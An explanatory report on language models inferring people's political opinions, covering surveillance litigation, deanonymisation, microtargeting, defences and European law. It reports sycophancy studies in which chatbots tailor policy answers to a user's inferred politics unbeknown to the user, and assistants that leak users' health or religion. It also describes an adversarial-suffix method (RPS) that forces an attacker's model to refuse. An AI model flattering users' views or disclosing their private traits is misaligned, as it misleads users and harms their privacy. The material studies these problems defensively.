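The California court ruled on 28 August 2026 that two parts of immigration law are unconstitutional when the government enforces them against protected speech. One lets the Secretary of State declare a noncitizen deportable on foreign-policy grounds, and the other lets him revoke a visa at his discretion at any time. The government had used the visa provision against people who wrote an article in a student newspaper, made pro-Palestinian comments or celebrated the killing of the commentator Charlie Kirk. Its lawyers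 conceded that this provision, as the students challenged it, restricts speech according to viewpoint. The court could declare the deportation provision unconstitutional but could not issue an injunction against it, because federal law lets only the Supreme Court do that.

A third case, which has not reached trial, centres on artificial intelligence. In October 2025, the United Automobile Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The unions' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the departments use AI and other automated tools to search the social media of noncitizens living lawfully in the country for views the government dislikes. They say the programme concentrates on people with university ties. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that the unions also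 object to a requirement that visa holders who reapply from inside the country make their social media profiles public.

The complaint defines the programme as surveillance of "expressive activity documented online", which means stated opinions. But some of the views on its list, such as "hostile attitudes" towards American culture and "hateful ideology", are so vague that finding them would involve guesswork. For example, a program that labels a joke about a flag ceremony has to infer whether the person who made it is hostile to American culture.

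The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that immigration law bars the order the unions want and that the unions have no standing to sue (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the request on 1 October 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) calls this the first major ruling the unions have won. The ruling allows the case to proceed but doesn't establish that the AI programme exists in the form the unions describe, because at this stage a judge generally asks only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true.

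A government that wanted to predict unstated opinions could run a model on the accounts it already monitors. These cases don't show this happening, though the risk is easy to see. If the opinion were rare, most of the people the model flagged probably wouldn't hold it. They would find the mistake hard to contest because, unlike a student arrested over an article, they would have no statement of their own to point to.

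### People who stop speaking

People can change what they say without knowing exactly how a monitoring programme works. The unions surveyed their members, and EFF reports how many of those aware of the programme said they had changed their social media activity because of it.

| Respondents aware of the programme | UAW | CWA |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 60% | Over 30% |
| Noncitizens | Over 80% | Over 40% |

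According to the complaint, union members had held back posts, deleted old ones or closed their accounts, most often to avoid criticising the Trump administration. Some also avoided rallies or public association with their union. One member said that fear of the programme had kept them from reporting unpaid wages. The complaint also says that some US citizens keep quiet to protect noncitizen relatives and friends.

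These figures probably overstate how common such self-censorship is. The unions gathered them for a lawsuit that depends on showing harm, and members who felt threatened had more reason to respond. The percentages also leave out anyone who hadn't heard of the programme. Still, the gap between noncitizens and everyone else is what we would expect if people were responding to a real threat. The California court accepted that the student and the newspaper's members had reasonable grounds to fear retaliation if they gave their names.

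Deleting political posts helps protect people from a program that looks for stated opinions, but it protects them less from one that predicts opinions. GPT-4o could often infer Reddit users' party even after Lee and colleagues had filtered out political posts. If governments began to predict opinions as well, people might feel they had to stop writing about religion, health or music too, though no one has measured whether they would.

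### Chatbots that adapt to the user's politics

A chatbot can use an inferred opinion when talking to the person who holds it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 38 students at American colleges, of whom 17 were liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative. For two weeks the students asked a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. They averaged 90 questions each, on subjects such as coursework, cooking and travel.

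The researchers then gave each student's conversation to GPT-4.1 Mini and to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and asked for a paragraph on the student's political views. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's paragraph at least somewhat accurate in 71 per cent of cases (27 people) and Claude's in 45 per cent (17 people). The models could decline to guess and did so far more often about politics than about personality, so refusals may partly explain Claude's lower figure.

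Next, each model explained one policy the government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. It did this once with the student's conversation and once without. The students saw both explanations in random order and rated how closely each matched their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

On average, having the conversation made no significant difference to the match. But when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, the match was about a quarter to half a point closer than when it couldn't infer them. One point separates "somewhat dissimilar" from "somewhat similar". A liberal and a conservative who ask the same neutral question about immigration may therefore read about different policies, without either knowing that the answer depended on who was asking.

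The effect is modest and the evidence for it is limited. Thirty-eight students can't represent chatbot users in general. A vague paragraph about someone's politics can seem accurate to many people, and the students who found the paragraph accurate also judged how well the explanations matched their views. Jain and colleagues also didn't separate students who had stated a political opinion to the chatbot from those who had only given hints.

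In another respect, the study may understate the effect, because commercial chatbots often store a short profile of each user and the political test used only full conversations. The researchers did try profiles in a separate test of personal advice. It used Reddit stories whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. In 30 per cent of its answers without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. Adding a profile of the user raised that rate by about 45 percentage points, while adding the full conversation raised it by 12. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models in the advice test, showed no significant change, so the problem may be fixable. The political test did not include GPT-5.1.

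### Assistants that give their users away

Personal assistants based on language models also write to other people on a user's behalf. Suppose an assistant's stored records show that its user has diabetes. When it books her a hotel room for a work trip, it asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the colleague who arranges the trip can infer this from the requests.

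In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They invented ten people and ten private attributes: six health conditions, two religions (Judaism and Islam), financial distress and low income. In each case, they added to one person's stored memories three records, such as a tax document that listed insulin, that pointed to one attribute. The assistant then answered one of ten routine messages about topics such as flights, lodging or a company dinner. After they left out implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man, 950 cases remained.

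A second language model played the recipient. It saw only the assistant's reply and made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. The researchers left out tasks that required the assistant to act on the private information. They also repeated every case without the three records, because a recipient may name the right attribute by luck, and calculated

leakage = share of cases guessed with the records − share guessed without them.

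For example, if the recipient named Judaism in 30 per cent of cases with the records and 5 per cent without them, the leakage would be 25 per cent. The table shows the results for assistants told not to overshare sensitive information.

| Assistant | Attribute named outright | Leaked, first guess | Leaked, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
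| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

The first three assistants almost never named the attribute, yet the recipient could often infer it. The instruction did help, since without it GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 10.3 per cent of cases and leaked it in 40.8 per cent. It had almost no effect on how well the assistants did their jobs. Neither having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer nor removing the name of the condition from its records reliably reduced the leakage. With the name removed, the assistant still had information about the insulin and still requested the fridge.

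These are worst-case figures. Each assistant wrote five replies per case, and the case counted as a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single message could be as low as about a fifth of the figure in the table. The recipient also had instructions to look for private attributes, whereas most hotel clerks don't look for them. Huang and colleagues report how often the recipient guessed correctly but not how often it guessed wrong, so we can't tell how far a real recipient should trust such a guess.

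The study didn't cover political opinions, and its figures probably don't apply to them. Diabetes and religious dietary rules create practical needs that an assistant trying to be helpful will mention, whereas a view on taxes rarely affects what someone needs from a hotel. An assistant might still reveal its user's politics by asking for an evening off for a party meeting. It might also reveal the user's religion, and the recipient might use that to guess at the user's politics, which could easily be wrong.

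### Putting a name to an opinion

An inferred opinion does little harm to someone nobody can identify. If a model infers that the Reddit user "bluekettle42" supports same-sex marriage, no employer or relative can act on it until someone links the account to a person.

Language models have made it easier to connect anonymous accounts to the people behind them. In a February 2026 study, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether the models could match anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In the best result, the models identified 68 per cent of the people, and 90 per cent of their matches were correct. The best method without a language model identified almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

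The researchers could check a match only when they already knew the answer. Some test subjects, for example, were users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. People who take care to keep their accounts apart are probably harder to identify, so the 68 per cent doesn't apply to anonymous users in general.

Linking an opinion to a name lets other people act on it. A landlord, for example, can refuse to rent to the person who holds it. It also exposes opinions that people stated openly because they believed they were anonymous. A woman whose church opposes same-sex marriage may have defended same-sex marriage online for years under a pseudonym, and anyone who links the account to her can read her opinion without having to predict it.

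Linking a person's accounts also makes predictions about them more accurate, because the model has more text to work from. For example, someone who writes about films under one name and health under another reveals more through the two accounts together than through either one alone.

Errors in the match add to errors in the prediction. Suppose that a match is right 90 per cent of the time and a guess about the author's politics 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are right is

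0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In one case in ten, the name belongs to a stranger, who may have to answer for posts she has never seen.

Governments can also obtain names by legal order. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2026 that ICE had paid contractors millions of dollars to identify accounts it considered a threat, and had sent subpoenas to social media companies for the names behind them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. When the Department of Homeland Security sought names from Reddit this way, the company objected that its users were engaged in protected speech. A company can refuse a subpoena and a court can review it, but an agency that identifies an author from their posts can do so without anyone else knowing or having the chance to object.

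### Political campaigns

Political campaigns were acting on predicted opinions before language models existed. In the United States, they buy voter files in which companies have scored each registered voter's likely party and views, and they use the scores to decide whose doors to knock on. Such predictions can be useful even when most of them are wrong, as in the earlier example of letters to supporters of a small party.

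Another use is tailoring messages to each person's predicted views, though the evidence for it is weaker. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested many messages on survey participants and used the results to choose the best message for each type of person. When all the messages concerned the same policy, this targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policies, and choosing by several characteristics worked no better than choosing by one.

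Language models can write a new message for every reader, but in one experiment, tailored messages were not measurably more persuasive than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four issues and tested them on 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader's demographics and politics moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

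Conversations may offer more scope for tailoring than single messages. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had a few personal facts about its opponent, including political affiliation. Without those facts, its lead was too small to rule out chance. But in a much larger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation mattered less than the models' training and the instructions they received.

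The participants in the language-model experiments supplied their own details, so the tailoring rested on accurate information. A campaign that has to infer people's views will do worse, because some of them will get the wrong message. Suppose a generic message moves people by 5 points, a tailored one moves them by 6 if the campaign has guessed their view correctly, and the wrong tailored message moves them by 2. If the guess is right with probability a, tailoring beats the generic message only when

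6a + 2(1 − a) > 5,

which means that a must be above 0.75. Most of the predictions of individual opinions in the earlier sections fall short of that.

So little evidence so far supports the fear that campaigns will use inferred opinions to manipulate each voter separately, although none of these experiments used the most capable current models. European rules also limit this kind of targeting. A more ordinary harm comes from how campaigns choose whom to contact. A campaign that trusts its scores will spend little on people it has labelled as opponents or as unlikely to vote. If the model mistakes an independent for a firm partisan, she may not hear from any campaign that wants to persuade her.

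## Technical defences against inference

Technical defences can limit what a guesser learns about one person or stop a particular model from guessing, but they can't change the patterns in a population. Who has to adopt a defence depends on where it acts.

| Where it acts | What it does | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Text, before anyone shares it | Rewrites or removes clues | The writer, or the site she posts on |
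| Stored embedding | Erases one trait from the numbers, or adds noise to them | The company that stores it |
| Model | Makes it decline to guess | The company that runs it |
| Survey archive | Limits who sees the answers and how many they can link | The survey organisation |

### Why deleting names and places isn't enough

Standard anonymisation software blanks out certain kinds of words, such as names, addresses and dates. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clue that this software misses. A Reddit user mentions having "walked just by there" to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark appeared in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the user probably lived there at the time.

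In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 acted as the attacker. It correctly inferred 86.7 per cent of the labelled attributes from the original comments, and still got 66.3 per cent right after Microsoft's Azure software had masked the comments. The masking also spoiled the text. When people rated a set of synthetic comments, only 37 per cent of the masked versions were ones that most raters would have posted.

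Staab and colleagues' alternative uses two language models. The first infers the writer's attributes from the text and identifies the clues it used. The second rewrites the passages containing those clues, mostly by making them vaguer. These steps repeat on each new version until the first model can no longer infer any attributes or a set number of rounds is reached.

Suppose someone writes that she was nine when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Deleting "25" doesn't hide her age, because a reader can still work it out from the iPhone's release in 2007. The attacker's next guess would reveal the remaining clue, and the next rewrite could remove it.

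With GPT-4 in both roles, the attacker's accuracy fell to 45.3 per cent after three rounds and 41.6 per cent after five. Two rounds with feedback protected the writers better than five rounds without it. Raters would have posted 93 per cent of the rewritten comments. But each round removes some of the meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters' score for how well the text preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

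Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model may infer personal details from text where GPT-4 fails to. A writer who uses a commercial model to hide such details also has to send them to its provider first. Open models that run on the writer's own computer avoid this, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4. *GRASP* (2026) trains a much smaller model to do the guessing, rewriting and quality checks by itself.

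Few people could rewrite their own text by hand to prevent these inferences. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments and asked which attributes a language model could infer. Participants did only a little better than chance. When they were told the answer and rewrote the text to hide it, they blocked the inference in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for ChatGPT and 12 to 24 per cent for a tool that removes identifiers. They most often paraphrased, which worked worst, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the clue. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

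### Making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a technique that makes the attacker's model decline to answer. Its rewriting method, TRACE, refines the loop above. A small open model identifies the words it attends to most when inferring the attribute, and another model lists the steps by which someone could infer it. The rewriting model then uses both the words and the steps.

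The trick, called RPS, leaves the text alone and adds a string of characters to the end. It looks for a string s that makes the attacker's model begin its answer with "I" and continue with "cannot" or "apologize". To do this, it tries to maximise

J(s) = log P("I") + 5 × log P("cannot" or "apologize" | "I").

The search replaces a few tokens of the string at random, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. It requires the probabilities the attacker's model assigns to each token, so Yan and colleagues used it only against open models.

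The table shows the share of attributes each model inferred correctly from 525 synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Attacker's model | No defence | Staab and colleagues' loop | TRACE | TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 54% | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 56% | 23% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57% | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 50% | 22% | 18% | 3% |
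| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 27% | 25% | – |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 26% | 24% | – |

TRACE improves little on the older loop here, but it helps more when a weaker model does the rewriting. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the text, GPT-4o's accuracy was 28 per cent after TRACE and 39 per cent after the older loop. On a small set of real Reddit comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 79 to 30 per cent.

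The figures near zero make RPS look more protective than it is. They count a refusal as a wrong answer, but an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess. Yan and colleagues calculate that random guessing would bring the attacker's success rate back to 13 or 14 per cent. Random guessing about which of two parties someone supports would be right half the time.

An attacker can also remove the string. When GPT-4o cleaned up the text first, accuracy rose again to 24 per cent for Llama 2 (7B) and 34 per cent for Llama 3.1. Both figures are still well below those without the defence, but the protection no longer looks close to complete. Strings made for one open model often worked on another, though the experiments don't show whether they would work on a commercial one.

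RPS hardly affects the text's usefulness by the researchers' measure, because the original words stay the same and the combined text scores about 98 per cent for similarity of meaning. But the search builds the added string from random tokens, and a forum post that ends in gibberish would look odd to human readers.

### Whether rewriting would hide an opinion

These experiments all used the eight personal facts from the earlier Reddit study, such as age, income and place of birth, and none tested opinions.

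Tests of defences that hide facts give mixed evidence about whether opinions can be hidden. After three rounds of Staab and colleagues' loop, GPT-4 named the right city in only 1 per cent of cases but the right country in 46 per cent. Broad categories, such as a person's country or political party, are harder to hide because many different details point to them. However, TRACE lowered Llama 2's accuracy on gender from 79 to 53 per cent, which is close to chance for a question with two main answers. But those comments were short and synthetic, and a real user may have years of posts.

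A writer's choice of subject is also hard to disguise. In one case, GPT-4 removed every reference to the writer's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, and the attacker still guessed correctly that she was a woman. Similarly, someone who often argues about religion may reveal her politics partly through her interest in it. Lee and colleagues found that filtering out whole political posts didn't stop GPT-4o from inferring many Reddit users' party. Rewriting the clues in the remaining posts might work better, but no published study seems to have tested this on opinions.

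*IncogniText* (2024) instead rewrites a person's text to suggest a specific false attribute, so a 30-year-old might seem to be 45. Many people wouldn't mind that, but the same method applied to opinions could make a supporter of same-sex marriage sound like an opponent. She might find that worse than having her real view inferred.

### Erasing a trait from an embedding

A company that stores embeddings of its users' messages could try to remove information about one trait from the embeddings and keep the rest for search. One way is adversarial training, which uses two neural networks with opposing goals. One network is trained to predict the trait from the embeddings. The other is trained to alter the embeddings so that the prediction fails, while keeping them useful for another task, such as sorting messages by topic.

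Even if the network used in training can't predict an attribute from an embedding, a different network may be able to. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested how well adversarial training and several other methods removed gender from embeddings of short biographies and race from embeddings of tweets. Even after the best of the existing methods, new classifiers were 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

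Linear concept erasure is guaranteed to work only against classifiers that add up weighted numbers, such as the linear probes described earlier. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that embeddings give such a probe no useful information about a person's group if and only if the average embedding is the same for every group.

| Person | Original embedding | After erasure |
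|---|---|---|
| Supporter A | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Supporter B | (1, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Opponent C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Opponent D | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The supporters' average is (1, 0) and the opponents' is (−1, 0), so the first number reveals a person's opinion. Erasure removes the direction in which the averages differ, so both become (0, 0). A probe's average score is then the same for supporters and opponents, whatever weights it uses. A probe trained in the usual way can do no better than give all four people the same probability. In real embeddings the numbers are correlated, so the method first rescales them to find the smallest change that makes the averages equal.

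But a classifier can still tell the groups apart every time by squaring the second number, which gives 9 for both supporters and 1 for both opponents. The guarantee doesn't cover this because squaring isn't linear, and even a small neural network could learn something equivalent.

Linear erasure can remove an attribute from embeddings with little effect on other predictions. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of biographies, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. They suspect that no practical method can protect against all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the embeddings, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose.

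Newer methods have made some progress. After erasure with Akbari and colleagues' own method, every nonlinear classifier they tried did only about as well as guessing at recovering the trait. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only mildly when the embeddings came from a DeepSeek model and the professions were available during erasure. It fell more with an older model or without that information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise found that strong erasure often means discarding a large part of the embedding. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee of erasure under certain conditions, and notes that with earlier nonlinear methods it is unclear whether the trait is gone or just harder to recover.

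### When the permitted use reveals the opinion

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the trait being erased correlates with the task the embeddings are meant for, linear erasure must either destroy the linear information needed for that task or leave some information about the trait.

Suppose a company wants its embeddings to show whether a message is about church, but not whether the writer opposes same-sex marriage. Half of the messages are about church. Opponents wrote 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that a score computed from the embeddings averages 1 for church messages and 0 for others, whatever the writer's opinion. Since 80 per cent of opponents' messages are about church, opponents' messages have an average score of 0.8, while everyone else's average 0.2.

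Erasure requires the two averages to be equal. One way to achieve this is for the score to stop distinguishing church messages from others, which defeats its purpose. If it keeps the gap of 1 between the topics, opponents must on average score

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

lower than supporters who write on the same topic. Anyone who knows a message's topic can then use the score as a clue to the writer's opinion.

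He and colleagues confirmed this on chest X-rays and photographs of faces. After ordinary linear erasure, classifiers could still detect the trait among images with the same label. The researchers' alternative removes only the differences within each label. This keeps the embeddings more useful but leaves whatever the label itself reveals. In the church example, someone who knew a message was about church could still guess that its writer opposes same-sex marriage and be right 80 per cent of the time.

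### Adding noise to embeddings

A company can also add noise, a small random amount, to every number in an embedding. Disrupting word-for-word recovery of the text should take less noise than hiding the topic or the writer's politics, because exact wording depends on finer differences in the numbers. Unlike erasure, noise isn't aimed at any one trait, so enough of it to hide an opinion will also blur the similarities between messages that make search work.

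The bell-curve model used earlier for rare opinions gives a rough estimate of the protection. Suppose a score computed from one embedding separates supporters from opponents with an AUC of 0.86. Adding noise as large as the scores' own spread within each group widens that spread by a factor of √2 and lowers the AUC to 0.78, which is a modest gain for that much noise.

The gain also disappears if the company stores many messages from each person. Averaging 25 embeddings with independent noise cuts the noise to a fifth, since √25 = 5. If the person's underlying score is the same in each, the AUC returns to almost 0.86. Adding identical noise to all of one person's embeddings would prevent this but make her messages harder to compare with other people's. A differential-privacy guarantee for each embedding would require even more noise, because the stored numbers would have to look much the same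 whoever had written the message.

Erasure and noise protect users mainly from thieves and outside database suppliers. A company that wants to infer its users' opinions can use the original messages if it still has them.

### Models that decline to guess

If the company that runs a model makes it refuse to infer people's opinions, everyone benefits without having to do anything. As a precedent, OpenAI trained the voice version of GPT-4o to refuse unfounded inferences about a speaker's religious beliefs or political attributes, among other things, according to *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025).

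That rule covers people's voices, and GPT-4o seems to draw conclusions from writing much more readily. In the forum study described earlier, it named a party for thousands of users. It also inferred 71 per cent of the attributes in Yan and colleagues' undefended comments, which it couldn't have done if it had often refused. There seems to be no published figure for how often current models refuse to infer opinions from text.

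A broad refusal would also hinder legitimate work. A survey researcher imputing missing answers sends much the same request as an employer screening job applicants, and a model can't easily check which of them is asking.

Related work tries to make models more discreet with information they already have. An instruction not to overshare roughly halved the leaks from one assistant that Huang and colleagues tested. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, tried changing the model's hidden states instead. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for it to keep a secret. In one, a friend has confided that she has an eating disorder, and a colleague asks why she has been away so much. The model gave away private information in 42.5 per cent of the scenarios.

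The researchers had found three directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to features of contextual integrity: the kind of information, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared. They added all three to the hidden state h,

h′ = h + α(v₁ + v₂ + v₃),

where α sets the strength. With α at 1, the model gave away private information in 0.5 per cent of the scenarios. (The paper prints 5 per cent in places, but its stated reduction of 98.8 per cent fits only the lower figure.)

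This also made the model much less helpful. On 200 ordinary requests unrelated to privacy, its helpfulness score fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible. At half the strength it was 1.04. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as manageable at lower strengths, but they report no helpfulness scores below half strength. A model that can barely answer a question won't reveal many secrets, so it's hard to know how much of the privacy improvement came from the loss of helpfulness. The experiment also tested whether a model keeps a secret it has been told, which is different from declining to infer one.

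Refusals and steering restrict only people who use the model through its provider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the steering or train the model not to refuse. They may not need a large model, since small open models and conventional classifiers also had some success in the earlier experiments. A provider's refusals therefore stop casual misuse more reliably than misuse by a government or data broker with its own computers.

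### Safeguards in survey archives

Models can use the records in survey archives to predict answers that people declined to give. The simplest safeguard is to restrict access. Researchers apply for the data, agree not to identify anyone, and may have to work on the archive's own computers. This makes it harder for outsiders to attach a name to a record or combine the record with other data. It doesn't hide population patterns, which appear in published tables. It also slows down research and makes results harder for outsiders to check.

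An archive could instead release fewer linked answers per person, for example by splitting a record of 200 answers into four separate files of 50. The protection would probably be modest, because Kim and Lee's model was already fairly accurate at imputation with 50 questions. The cost to research would be large. A full record lets researchers compare

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

pairs of questions, and the four files together allow only

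4 × (50 × 49 / 2) = 4,900.

So researchers would lose three-quarters of the pairs. Putting closely related questions in different files would protect people better, since the answers to those questions predict one another best, but these are often the answers researchers most want to compare. The files would also have to leave out details such as age, occupation and town, which someone could use to join them together again.

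A consent form could say that the organisation will estimate answers a person doesn't give, but will use the estimates only in totals and never attach them to her. She would then know what declining a question achieves and could hold the organisation to its promise, although the estimates would be no less accurate. The organisation could support the promise by keeping its estimates out of the files it releases, though anyone with access to her other answers could calculate new ones.

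Asking for more explicit consent may discourage some people from taking part. If their views differ from those of the people who stay, the survey becomes less representative.

### When everything a person says is a clue

Hiding a fact may mean deleting a few revealing details, as with the hook turn in Melbourne. An opinion may leave traces in almost everything a person writes. Suppose a woman mentions ten things about her life, such as her church, her car and her children's school. Each one raises the odds that she opposes same-sex marriage by a factor of 1.3. If the odds start out even and the clues are independent, they end up at

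1.3¹⁰ = 13.8 to 1,

or a 93 per cent chance. Deleting three of the clues only lowers the chance to 86 per cent. To bring it below 60 per cent, she would have to delete nine of the ten.

Real clues overlap, so ten of them wouldn't usually add up to so much certainty. But the overlap also makes deletion less effective, because the remaining clues repeat some of what the deleted ones revealed.

The inference about this woman doesn't depend on any single sentence, so a program that protects her has to change most of what she says about herself. It can make her posts so vague that her friends learn little from them, or invent a different life for her. Neither would help with posts that other people have already copied.

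## The law on inferred opinions

European law treats a guess about a named person's politics as information about that person, and protects it more strictly than their age or address. In the United States, protection depends on the state where the person lives, and most state lists of sensitive data leave out political opinions.

### Whether a guess is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This definition clearly covers a home address, but it less obviously covers a guess about how someone votes, because the guess may be based almost entirely on facts about other people.

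Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, based its defence on this point. The company sells addresses to advertisers as well as delivering letters, and in 2017 it began estimating people's politics. *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes the method. Polling firms asked people anonymously whether they were interested in election advertising, and recorded their age, education, income and place of residence. The company divided the population into marketing groups by similar details, then used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely each group's members were to want advertising from each of five parties. It gave everyone in a group the same "party affinities", from very low to very high, without asking for their consent.

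Guessing from demographics is one of the weaker methods described in this report. Suppose 25 per cent of the public would like to hear from a certain party, compared with 40 per cent of one marketing group. The company could reasonably rate the whole group "high", even though 60 per cent of its members aren't interested.

The company argued that an affinity described an anonymous group and was at most a guess about any member. If it counted as personal data, the company said, publishing election results would be illegal too, since they also let people assign a voter to a group. The court disagreed because election results don't attach a prediction to anybody's name, whereas the company had attached predictions to names to help parties decide whom to contact. The affinity was therefore information about the person, however the company had calculated it.

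The company's argument resembles the smoking argument, which is that applying a population pattern to someone doesn't violate her privacy. The court accepted that anonymous statistics are usually not personal data, which is consistent with part of that argument. But under the GDPR, a pattern becomes personal data once someone applies it to a named individual and records the result.

### Whether the guess is sensitive

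Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special category data" unless an exception applies. The category includes data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, and data concerning health or sexual orientation. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing them. The main exception is explicit consent. Others cover information that the person has "manifestly made public" and research with suitable legal safeguards.

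Many opinions fall outside Article 9 because they are neither political nor religious, such as a view on whether Batman could beat Spiderman. A view on same-sex marriage, by contrast, is political and often religious too.

Österreichische Post argued that data can reveal an opinion only if they come from something the person has said or done. Austria's Supreme Court had already rejected this argument in April 2021, in a lawsuit by a man whom the company had linked to the far-right Freedom Party. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted its reasoning in December. Both courts held that Article 9 is meant to protect people from discrimination, and that a presumed opinion can expose someone to it just as a real one can. Low affinities counted too, because disliking a party or being indifferent to all of them is also a political attitude.

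The Supreme Court held, however, that data aren't sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics. The case therefore involved three kinds of data, each with a different legal status.

| Data | Personal? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous polls and election results | Usually not | No |
| A named person's age and address | Yes | Not in themselves |
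| The affinity attached to her name | Yes | Yes |

The Austrian courts left open whether ordinary details such as an address become sensitive when a company uses them to work out someone's politics.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on indirect evidence in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20) on 1 August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials' declarations of interests to appear online, including the name of their spouse or partner. A reader can infer an official's sexual orientation from that name. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *CJEU issue decision on special category data* that the question before the court included cases where that inference is wrong.

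The CJEU held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data. Article 9 covers data "revealing" some traits, such as political opinions, and data "concerning" others, such as sexual orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court refused to read "concerning" as requiring a more direct link to the trait than "revealing" does, because that would have protected some sensitive traits less than others.

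Two later judgments go further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it's only probable that the medicines are for the customers themselves. The court didn't say how probable this has to be.

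If someone runs a language model on an identifiable person's posts and records "probably votes Green", the result is almost certainly sensitive data. Posting publicly doesn't let others use the inference freely. A woman who defends same-sex marriage under her own name has arguably made that opinion public, but she hasn't published how she votes. The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In a case he brought, the CJEU similarly held in 2024 that this didn't entitle Meta to use data about his orientation collected elsewhere for personalised advertising.

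### When the guess is wrong

An inferred opinion has the same legal protection whether it is right or wrong, but a wrong one is hard to get corrected. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. But if the affinity recorded for a woman means that 40 per cent of people like her want to hear from a party, it may be accurate even if she detests the party. To have it changed, she would probably have to tell the company her real opinion.

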